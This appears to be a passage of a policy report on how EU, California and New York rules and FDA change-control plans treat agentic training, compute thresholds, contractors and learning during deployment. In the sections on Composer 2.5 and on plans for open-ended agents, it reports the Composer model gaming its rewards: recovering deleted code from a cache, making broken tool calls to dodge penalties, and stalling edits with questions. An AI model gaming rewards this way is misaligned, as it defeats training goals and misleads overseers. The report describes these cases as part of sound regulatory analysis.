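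The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and track the computation throughout the model's lifecycle. Suppose a larger model had used 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at release. An agentic stage of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10²⁵, just past the AI Act's threshold, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. A provider that won an exemption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk must also notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. If the Commission had granted the exemption partly because the model used no tools, agentic training would probably be such a change.

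The model in the running example stays well below the threshold, so its agentic stage would appear only in documentation that the provider keeps and hands over on request. The authorities might not know when to ask for it, because under the lifecycle rule the provider has no new model to announce. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Under the guidelines, providers who have not signed the Commission's code of practice may receive more requests than others, including about modifications.

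The Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from keeping the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content, but a summary of data sources might not show that a model was trained to use tools.

An earlier draft would have made the agentic stage much more visible. Under the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a provider's changes to its own model would have produced a distinct model if they used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and each distinct model would have needed its own documentation and public summary. The example's agentic stage is 80 times that size. But the preference optimization and the reasoning training also exceed the limit, so one product could have counted as four models.

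The draft would also have let the provider restart its count of computation. The final guidelines prevented this, since a provider's later training is "never a new model" in Orrick's summary, but they let the agentic stage go unreported. A running total of agentic training for each model would avoid both problems if the provider had to file a dated amendment each time the total grew by a fixed amount.

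### Who decides what is substantial

California's SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but it does not define the phrase. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report.

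The developer therefore decides, within limits, what counts as a substantial modification. It must publish its criterion and follow it, and if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A smaller developer must also report substantial modifications but needs no framework, so outsiders may never learn what test it applies. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to three of the law's definitions, but "substantially modified" is not one of the three.

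A criterion written in good faith could easily miss agentic training. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so a developer might treat a modification as substantial only if it raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities such as weapons knowledge. An agentic stage that made the model much better at long office tasks might leave those scores unchanged. Anthropic uses the same phrase when it recommends that developers update system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks, and it also leaves the judgment to the developer.

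Another California law uses a similar term. According to the digest at the head of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, existing law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they make a "substantial modification" available to the public. The documentation might reveal that a developer bought recorded agent sessions. It is less likely to reveal training in an environment, where the model produces most of the data itself.

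For declarations, drafters could define "substantially modified" by the amount of training rather than its results. A version would qualify if the developer had given it more than a stated amount of agentic training since the last declaration. Developers could measure this before release, and two developers assessing the same training would reach the same answer.

### Labels such as "experimental"

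How a company describes a release can also affect what it has to publish. SB 53 requires the report when a developer deploys a model, but its definition of deployment excludes making a model available to others primarily so that they can develop or evaluate it. A developer that offered its newly agentic model to the public as "experimental" could argue that its users were evaluating it. That argument would become weak once many people were using the model for ordinary work, but by then the report would be late.

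Such a label matters less in Europe. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until the provider places them on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, that happens when the provider first makes the model available in the EU, paid or free, as a download or through an online service. Even internal use can count if it is essential to a service for others.

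Calling a model "not a frontier model" would not help a developer in California either, because SB 53 defines frontier models by computation. A model below 10²⁶ operations therefore needs no report under the statute, however capable later training makes it.

A developer could also delay the question of whether to declare the training by keeping the modified model in-house. SB 53 partly covers this, since it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the summaries concern risk, they might not include how the developer trained the model.

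### When another company does the training

The lifecycle rule does not cover training by an unrelated company. That company is a downstream modifier, and it usually becomes the provider only if its training took more than a third of the original model's computation. In the running example:

limit = 4.32 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The agentic stage, at 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, is a sixth of that, so the company that carried it out would normally have nothing to document. The original developer did not do the training, so it would have nothing to add to its own documents either, and the stage that made the model an agent would go unrecorded.

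The result depends heavily on how the limit is set. The draft guidelines used the same fixed limit for other companies as for the original provider. The final guidelines also contain a fallback for modifiers who neither know nor can estimate how much computation went into the original model. If the original poses no systemic risk, their limit is a third of the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission usually regards a language model as general-purpose.

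| Test | Limit (FLOP) | Size of the agentic stage |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines | About 3 × 10²¹ | 80 times the limit |
| Final guidelines, original computation known | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | One-sixth of the limit |
| Final guidelines, original computation unknown | About 3.3 × 10²² | 7 times the limit |

A modifier that can estimate the original computation therefore has a limit about 43 times higher than one that cannot. Makers of open models often publish the number of weights and training tokens, which is enough for an estimate, so the higher limit will apply in many cases.

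The draft had a second test that the final text dropped. If the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP but the modification took the total above it, the modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company would have met this test. Under the final guidelines, it would usually have no duties, because the addition is only 22% of the original compute.

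### Why a ratio suits reinforcement learning poorly

The Commission says it uses a ratio because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would treat the two unequally. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and a modification doesn't change the number of weights, so the ratio in effect compares the amount of data used in the modification with the amount used in the original training.

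If the model in the example had 40 billion weights, another company would have to train it on 6 trillion tokens to reach the limit. In agentic training, that would be about 120 million sessions of 50,000 tokens each. Zhou and colleagues produced a capable research agent with 33,000 recorded sessions and some preference training, though their model was much smaller.

The one-third rule also shares a weakness with the proposed 15% rule, which is that more pre-training raises the limit. If the original developer had pre-trained the same model on twice as much text, a modifier could do about twice as much agentic training before reaching the limit.

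A modifier could also argue that it need not count rollouts in the one-third test. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. Their instruction to include privately generated data applies to the broader count used for systemic risk. Counting updates alone, at the earlier figure of 9 × 10²² FLOP, would put the agentic stage at a sixteenth of the limit.

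The European Commission deliberately set the limit high so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. According to its FAQ, most fine-tuning and minor adaptation should not make a company a provider. This is a good reason to exempt a small firm that teaches a model its product catalog, but a weaker reason to exempt large-scale agentic training, which few small firms carry out. The burden is also not always heavy. A modifier that crosses the limit generally has to document only its own modification, including any new training data, although it must assess the whole model afresh if the original posed systemic risk.

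*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research center CERRE, explains that a company may become the new provider of a finished AI system if its modification makes the system high-risk. Unlike the Act's test for the models inside such systems, this test does not use a ratio. It is difficult to apply to agents, whose intended purpose CERRE considers hard to discern.

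SB 53 is unclear about whether a company that modifies another developer's model must count the computing power used to pre-train it. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the company need not. But the next definition counts both the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company need not count another developer's pre-training, it could add a great deal of agentic training to that developer's frontier model without having to report it.

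Drafters could keep the one-third rule for ordinary fine-tuning and set a fixed declaration threshold for agentic training by anyone who releases the resulting model. If that threshold were 10²³ FLOP, as in the invented rule, the company in the example would have to declare its training stage, but the firm with the product catalog would not.

### Composer and Kimi

Some companies already go far beyond a third. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming software, launched the coding agent Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users found references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

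Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, replied that only about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. Dataconomy reports that Robinson also said Cursor was following the license, and that Moonshot's Kimi account confirmed Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for its customers. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Whether or not the launch contained a false statement, the name "Composer 2" gave readers no reason to look for another company's model underneath.

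If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much computation as Moonshot had, which is nine times the one-third limit. For Composer 2.5, released in May from the same base, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the total at 85%, or 5.7 times the original computation and 17 times the limit. The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications met its criterion but that the number might grow. These two appear to meet it easily.

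Much of this training was agentic. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pre-training on a code-heavy mix of data, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of Cursor's product. Fireworks AI describes each training run as a full development session with debugging and tool calls. Robinson's figure doesn't separate pre-training from reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning alone would exceed the limit if it made up more than a ninth of Cursor's share. An inspector couldn't tell whether it did from a declaration that gave only the total.

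Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also shows why the original developer, Moonshot, can't account for such training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some tasks, it removed a feature from a working program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. The model sometimes found ways around the exercise, and once recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools, and Moonshot could not have documented them when it released Kimi K2.5.

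If Cursor offers Composer in the EU under its own name, the guidelines point to Cursor as the provider. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. The AI Office's draft did suggest that a model trained only on code might fall outside the rules, but the argument is weaker for a model that began as a general one. It is also unclear whether Composer 2.5 would count as a new model or a later version of Composer 2, because the lifecycle rule starts from a large pre-training run and Cursor did not do the original pre-training.

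Cursor has published a good deal about its methods, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. A declaration rule would need to require the name of the base model, the amount of computation used in each phase and the source of the agent tasks, so that disclosure did not depend on users noticing a name.

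A change of ownership could move the same kind of training from one European rule to the other. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the two companies were about to launch a joint model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), and Cursor has told two US House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open models. If the group pre-trains its own base model and Cursor adds the agentic training, all of it may fall within one provider's lifecycle. In that case, the one-third test would no longer matter, and the agentic stage would become an update to an existing file.

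### Customers who train through a service

A company can train a model without holding its weights. Some providers sell reinforcement fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies tasks and a way to score the answers, and the provider runs the training on its own machines. The training is agentic if the tasks involve tools and several steps.

A footnote in the Commission's guidelines calls for a case-by-case assessment of which of the two has modified the model. Control over the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later Commission FAQ similarly considers the degree of modification and operational control over the resulting system.

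Whether anyone has to document the training depends on who counts as having modified the model. If the provider did, the customer's version is part of the provider's model lifecycle, and the provider must keep its documents current. If the customer did, the one-third test applies, and very few customers would come near the limit for a large model. The provider usually controls the weights, which suggests that it made the modification, and it might then have to document thousands of customers' versions.

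The provider and the customer also each have only part of the information. The provider can measure the computation exactly but may know little about the customer's environment, particularly if the tools run on the customer's own computers. The customer knows the tasks but may not know the model's size. A workable rule would have the provider add up each customer's agentic runs on a model and tell the customer when the total passes the threshold. The customer would then describe the tasks and tools, and the provider would file both parts as one declaration.

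## Does learning during deployment count as training?

A model can improve while people are using it, without a separate stage that a developer would think to declare. Suppose the developer in the running example obtains certification after the third stage and sells the model as an office assistant. Six months later, the assistant handles long tasks much better than it did at first. The surrounding software may have saved notes for the model to read, temporarily adjusted some weights for each task, or changed the weights permanently. Only the permanent change clearly counts as training under existing rules, and even that depends on which rule applies.

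### Notes that the model reads

Suppose the assistant files an expense claim, and the form rejects it because the date is in the wrong format. The assistant tries again and succeeds. The software then prompts the model to write down what it learned and stores the note in a database. When someone next asks for an expense claim, the software searches the database for notes on similar tasks and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The model reads that the form requires the day to come before the month, and enters the date correctly the first time.

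The weights are still the ones the inspector certified, and deleting the notes would return the assistant to its original behavior. The process resembles agentic reinforcement learning, since the model acts, sees the result and does better next time, but the invented rule does not apply because no reward changes the weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also excludes methods, such as prompting, that leave a model's parameters unchanged.

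Prompt tuning is a harder case. The developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short series of numbers, which the model processes as if they were the start of the prompt. The same kind of optimization produces these numbers and adapters, but a developer could truthfully call the numbers a prompt. Drafters could avoid a dispute over whether they count as one by covering any numbers that training has adjusted and that affect the model's output, wherever the developer stores them.

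### Weights changed for one task

In test-time training, the software trains the model for a single task and then discards the changes. Suppose a user supplies five solved puzzles and asks for the solution to a sixth. The software hides the answer to one solved puzzle at a time and has the model predict it from the others. It makes more training examples by reordering the puzzles or changing their details. It trains a small adapter on all these examples, uses the adapter to answer the sixth puzzle, and then deletes it, so the next user gets the original model.

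Training for each task takes very little computation. For a model with 40 billion weights and 100,000 tokens of practice material, training an adapter takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, at four operations per weight per token. The service would have to do this more than six million times to reach the invented rule's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A popular service might do that, but adding up the computation across tasks would make little sense, because no model ever contains more than one task's worth of the training.

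A declaration is more useful if it describes the procedure once and states a limit on the computation per task. Practice on solved puzzles is not agentic, but it would become so if the software let the model attempt a job several times with tools, scored the attempts, and updated the adapter before the final attempt. If the developer keeps the adapters, or later trains the main model on the same material, the training is no longer temporary and belongs in the model's running total.

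### Lasting updates from users

Cursor, the maker of the Composer coding agent, retrains its models from the reactions of live users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

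0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion raises the expected reward of Cursor's Tab model only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

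Each suggestion gets one response, so this is close to one-step training. Composer's updates, by contrast, are agentic, because the model reads files, runs commands and sees the results. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for serious declines, and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the updates to Composer 1.5 raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. They also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%.

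These gains are modest, but the training can continue indefinitely. Suppose the developer in the running example did the same with its 40-billion-weight model, using 2 billion tokens per update. Each update would take 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the invented rule's threshold. If every update counted as a separate run, the developer would never have to declare anything. A running total would pass the threshold after about 43 days and reach 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP after a year, 3.5 times the agentic stage in the original example.

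Cursor is unusual in working this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and give users a new model only in a named release every few months. Users' conversations may still influence the next release, but an inspector can at least examine a version with a name and a date. Cursor's example shows that continuous agentic training on live users is practical, but it is not evidence that the leading laboratories do it in their released models.

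### "Prior to deployment"

A European provider could cite the AI Act's preamble to justify leaving learning during deployment out of its compute total. According to *Recital 111*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the cumulative count includes computation for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment". Read strictly, this means the count stops on the day of release. The Commission's lifecycle rule, however, continues the count after release. Two providers with identical products could therefore follow different texts and report very different totals, each believing its own to be correct.

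The guidelines' reading is stronger. The recital introduces its list with "includes", so the list need not be complete. Cursor also trains each new version of Composer before releasing it, so if "the model" means the version now in use, even the strict reading covers every update behind it. The phrase "prior to deployment" still has a purpose, because without a limit like this a provider might have to count the computation behind every answer it gives customers.

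Online learning makes that limit hard to apply, because a customer's session is also a rollout. The computation behind the session served a customer who would have asked for the work anyway, but it also produced the training data. Counting it would raise each update in the example from 4.8 × 10²⁰ to 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the total would pass the threshold after 33 days instead of 43. Drafters could reasonably count this computation or exclude it, as long as they state which.

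The other two texts have different gaps. Under California's SB 53, a single five-hour update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification that requires a new report. Under MIRI's draft, each update is a training run, but each one in the example uses only about a twentieth of the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold. The developer would pass that threshold in just over four days if inspectors added the updates together.

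### Plans approved in advance

Even with a good count, nobody could certify a new version every five hours. Medical regulators have faced a slower version of this problem, because makers of diagnostic software want to retrain it as they collect more patient data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

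The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The first part describes each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It should state whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient. The second part is a protocol for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks set in advance. The third part weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

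The plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests setting clear limits on how far the software may change. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device treated as adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and it could not do worse than the original for particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

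The AI Act has a similar but much shorter rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4) (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. According to the timetable CERRE reports, these requirements will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

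*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. A provider of an agentic system could therefore write that the system "will continue to improve from user interactions", which would be true but could cover almost any change. A declaration rule that borrowed the European exception would also need to require as much detail as the FDA does.

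Regulators can also forbid learning in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator requires manufacturers to lock the algorithm and treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance shifts by a statistically significant amount. American practice is closer to this than the FDA's guidance might suggest. More than 1,500 devices with machine learning had FDA authorization by June 2026, but *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock them once they are on the market. Advance plans have therefore been used for occasional, controlled updates but very little for continuous learning.

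### Whether a plan could cover an open-ended agent

A change plan depends on knowing what the product is for. Fibresolve answers one medical question, so its maker can set a pass mark and test every version against it. A general-purpose agent has no such question, and CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment that defines an intended purpose, which leaves nothing to compare a later version with. In an August 2026 discussion paper quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA's device center warns that generative AI's range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing to be practical. The center also asks whether agentic devices need additional oversight but, as Covington notes, proposes no separate framework for them.

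Agents can also change in ways nobody planned. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in simulated tasks. That seems right for habits that annoy users, but users are less likely to complain about habits they like or don't notice.

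An update can also stay within its plan but make another system perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system rates the risk of surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients but shifts the distribution of ratings, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Agents that pass work to other agents would have the same problem.

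A plan is more realistic for an agent that works in one field with a fixed set of tools. The table adapts the main elements of an FDA plan to a coding agent like the one in the example.

| Element of the plan | Possible terms for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Updates to one model from users' coding sessions |
| Who makes it | Software trains the model, and a named engineer approves each release |
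| Where it applies | One version for all customers |
| Frequency | At most one update every five hours |
| Tests before release | Coding tasks, long sessions and attempts to exceed permissions, with fixed pass marks |
| Boundaries | No new tools or permissions, and at most 5 × 10²² FLOP before a new declaration |

The last limit would require a new declaration about every three weeks at the example's pace. CERRE suggests a safeguard with the same purpose for the AI Act, a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The term on customers could also matter soon, since Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations. Each version would need its own tests and running total.

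For a general assistant, a regulator might accept weaker evidence before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. The FDA is asking for views on this approach for generative AI devices. Innolitics strongly supports it in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), arguing that a study before release captures only one version at one moment. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, who would save money under this approach, but its point about pre-release studies is sound. The approach is riskier for an agent that can take irreversible actions, because monitoring may detect a mistake only after the damage is done.

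### Ability added without training

Change plans and running totals apply only to weights, so they don't cover the notes in the first example. A critic could object that this makes the whole rule easy to avoid, since a developer can move its agent's learning into memory and truthfully declare no further training. Tang's customer-service test gives this objection some experimental support, because software that guided the choice of tools helped twice as much as the preference training that followed. CERRE also lists new data sources, agent software and revised prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

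Repeating the tests on the system as people use it would be better than redefining saved notes as training, which would require a developer to declare every customer's preferred date format. The discussion paper behind the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* takes this approach, although the FDA stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the FDA wants manufacturers to test the product in the form that users will receive, not just the underlying model. A manufacturer that modified the device could test it again for the same capabilities.

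For an agent with memory, the inspector should run the same long tasks twice, once with an empty memory and once with the notes from several months of work. The difference would show how much ability the notes add. Every customer's notes are different, so the inspector would have to rely on a sample. Some notes would contain private information, which the developer must remove first. An inspector can read notes, which isn't possible with weights. If the developer later uses the notes or the sessions behind them to train a model, the wider duty to declare agent data would apply to that training.

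## Who declares when contractors, vendors or subsidiaries do the training?

Suppose the form in the running example asks the developer to list "the training we conducted", and the developer did the first three stages itself but paid another company for the agentic stage. It can then leave out the agentic stage without stating anything false. Many developers buy some of their agentic training from other firms, so a rule has to specify whose work a declaration covers.

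### How firms divide the work

Barber and Denain, in a post for Epoch AI, collected accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training environments. The startups typically sell a copy of a spreadsheet program or a booking website, with up to hundreds of tasks, each with a grader that is usually a program or a language model. The laboratory runs the training itself. Laboratories also build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, laboratories outsource much of the work because copying websites is routine engineering that can take them a long time.

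Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now supplies environments too. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and had more than five million experts in its network. This year it bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice on.

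Other suppliers have few employees. Halluminate, which simulates work in finance, has nine people, four top American laboratories as customers and annualized revenue of roughly $50 million (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Ooak, a Paris startup with about 30 people, says its annualized revenue is above $100 million (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). The company licenses emails, chats and project files from about 70 organizations, removes personal details and rebuilds the work as training environments.

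Spending figures for the buyers are less complete. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Neither that estimate nor Mercor's revenue separates environments from other products, so the size of the environment market is uncertain.

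### What each kind of purchase leaves out

| What the developer buys | Who changes the model's weights | What "training we conducted" omits |
|---|---|---|
| Environments and tasks | The developer | Who built them and what they reward |
| Recorded sessions or a reward model | The developer | The training and computation behind the purchase |
| Training of the weights | Another firm | The whole agentic stage |

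A developer that buys environments still runs the training. In the example, it would have to declare its 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP as usual, and the declaration would omit only what the model practiced. That omission can still matter. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. An inspector checking for this would need to know how the grader works, and the vendor may understand it better than the developer does. A line such as "one simulated website" would also be too vague, since it could mean a simple copy that costs around $20,000 or a faithful copy of a product like Slack that costs about $300,000.

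A developer that buys recorded sessions has no agentic run in its own records, because it only trains its model to imitate those sessions. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that in China, records of what users did in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and a complete record of a work task sells for about 10,000. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, as many records as Kimi-Dev used to become an agent would cost 5 to 15 million yuan. If a model produced the sessions, the developer's declaration also leaves out how that model learned to act. This gap is most likely at laboratories behind the leaders. One founder told Barber and Denain that such laboratories prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

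The European Commission's rule would cover part of this computation, since it counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data toward the systemic-risk threshold and makes no exception for data that someone else generated. The provider would have to ask the seller how much computation was used. But the provider need not count the computation used to train a reward model, so a purchased reward model could shape everything the agent learned without adding its training computation to the total.

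If another firm trains the weights, the developer in the example can report 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP and omit the entire agentic stage. This arrangement is more likely among ordinary companies, because a leading laboratory has strong reasons not to hand its weights to a contractor. Foody wants these companies as customers and suggests that they start from an open model and train it further with Mercor's help.

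### "On behalf of the provider"

The Commission's lifecycle rule covers a contractor's work because it includes development "on behalf of the provider", but the guidelines don't define that phrase. Training to order for a fee clearly qualifies, while a set of recorded sessions that a vendor made before it had a customer probably doesn't. The Commission's examples of who counts as a provider also don't include a parent company and its subsidiary. A subsidiary that trained a model on its parent's instructions was acting on the parent's behalf, but one that trained an agent for its own products and later passed the weights to its parent may not have been.

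A seller can also shift the duty to its customer. If a company supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use on the European market, a customer that builds the model into a European product anyway becomes the model's provider under the guidelines. The customer must then document training it did not carry out, using information from a seller that has no duties as a provider.

### Affiliates in California and New York

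SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million above which a developer has extra duties. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The law's definitions that deal with computation don't mention affiliates.

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and its subsidiary adds 2 × 10²⁵ of agentic training. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above California's threshold. The definition of a frontier model doesn't say whose computation counts, which favors adding the two together. The laboratory could argue that its subsidiary's training doesn't count because the statute's list of what the total "shall include" covers only modifications "the developer applies". That argument is fairly weak, since the list need not be complete.

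The laboratory has a better argument under the definition of a frontier developer, because neither company alone used enough computing power to meet it. On this reading, California would have a frontier model with no frontier developer to report it. The definition also covers a person who "initiated the training". That might include a laboratory that ordered the work, though the words more naturally describe training that has started but not finished. A court could decide that a parent company uses its subsidiary's computers, which would suit the law's purpose. But the legislature wrote "together with its affiliates" into the revenue test and left it out of this definition, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

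New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act defined large developers by their spending on computation, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. The amendment replaced those thresholds with California's revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's wording on computation and leaves "control" undefined.

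The New York text defines "person", which SB 53's list of definitions does not, and includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". A laboratory and a subsidiary that divide one training plan between them could well be such a group, in which case their combined 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would count. The phrase might even cover a laboratory and an independent contractor, but applying it to the ordinary sale of an environment would be a stretch.

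### Acquisitions, joint ventures and licenses

A developer that buys a company with an already trained agent can truthfully say that neither it nor anyone acting on its behalf conducted the training. New York's law would alert the regulator to some of these purchases, because a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it when ownership of a frontier model changes. For a private company, the statement names everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years. The statement doesn't describe training, so a declaration rule would have to require that the training record pass to the buyer with the weights.

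Some developers buy only part of a vendor. Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and sold data to all the main laboratories, but SemiAnalysis describes it as "mostly absorbed by Meta". An affiliate test would depend on whether Meta controls Scale, and absorbing most of a company's work doesn't settle that. Even if Meta does control Scale, it should not have to declare what other customers did with Scale's data. The rule should attribute training to the model that received it, and use ownership only to decide who must report.

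A control test does not cover weaker ties. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds training environments. Investments by individual employees would not normally give their employers control, so the law would treat Bespoke Labs as an independent supplier.

If two laboratories each own half of a joint venture and neither controls it, the venture is not an affiliate of either. Under New York's definition, it is a person and can itself be a frontier developer. But its owners' revenue would not count toward its size, so a new venture with few sales would not be a large developer. The act's civil penalties for failing to publish required documents apply only to large developers.

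The hardest case is an independent company that receives the weights, trains them at its own risk and licenses the result back. In the running example, the developer could give its model to such a company after the third stage, then sell the returned agent under its own name. If the company truly works for itself, it is not training on the developer's behalf and is a downstream modifier, well below the one-third limit. The Commission could reply that the company did the work for the developer, particularly if the two agreed on the license before training began. In New York, a developer could use a university in the same way, because the act exempts accredited colleges in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

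### Control tests and supplier statements

A declaration rule could start by treating all training by companies a developer controls as the developer's own. Control would include the power to direct how someone else trains a model. This would cover subsidiaries and take fairly little extra work, since corporate groups already track what they own, but it would miss independent suppliers.

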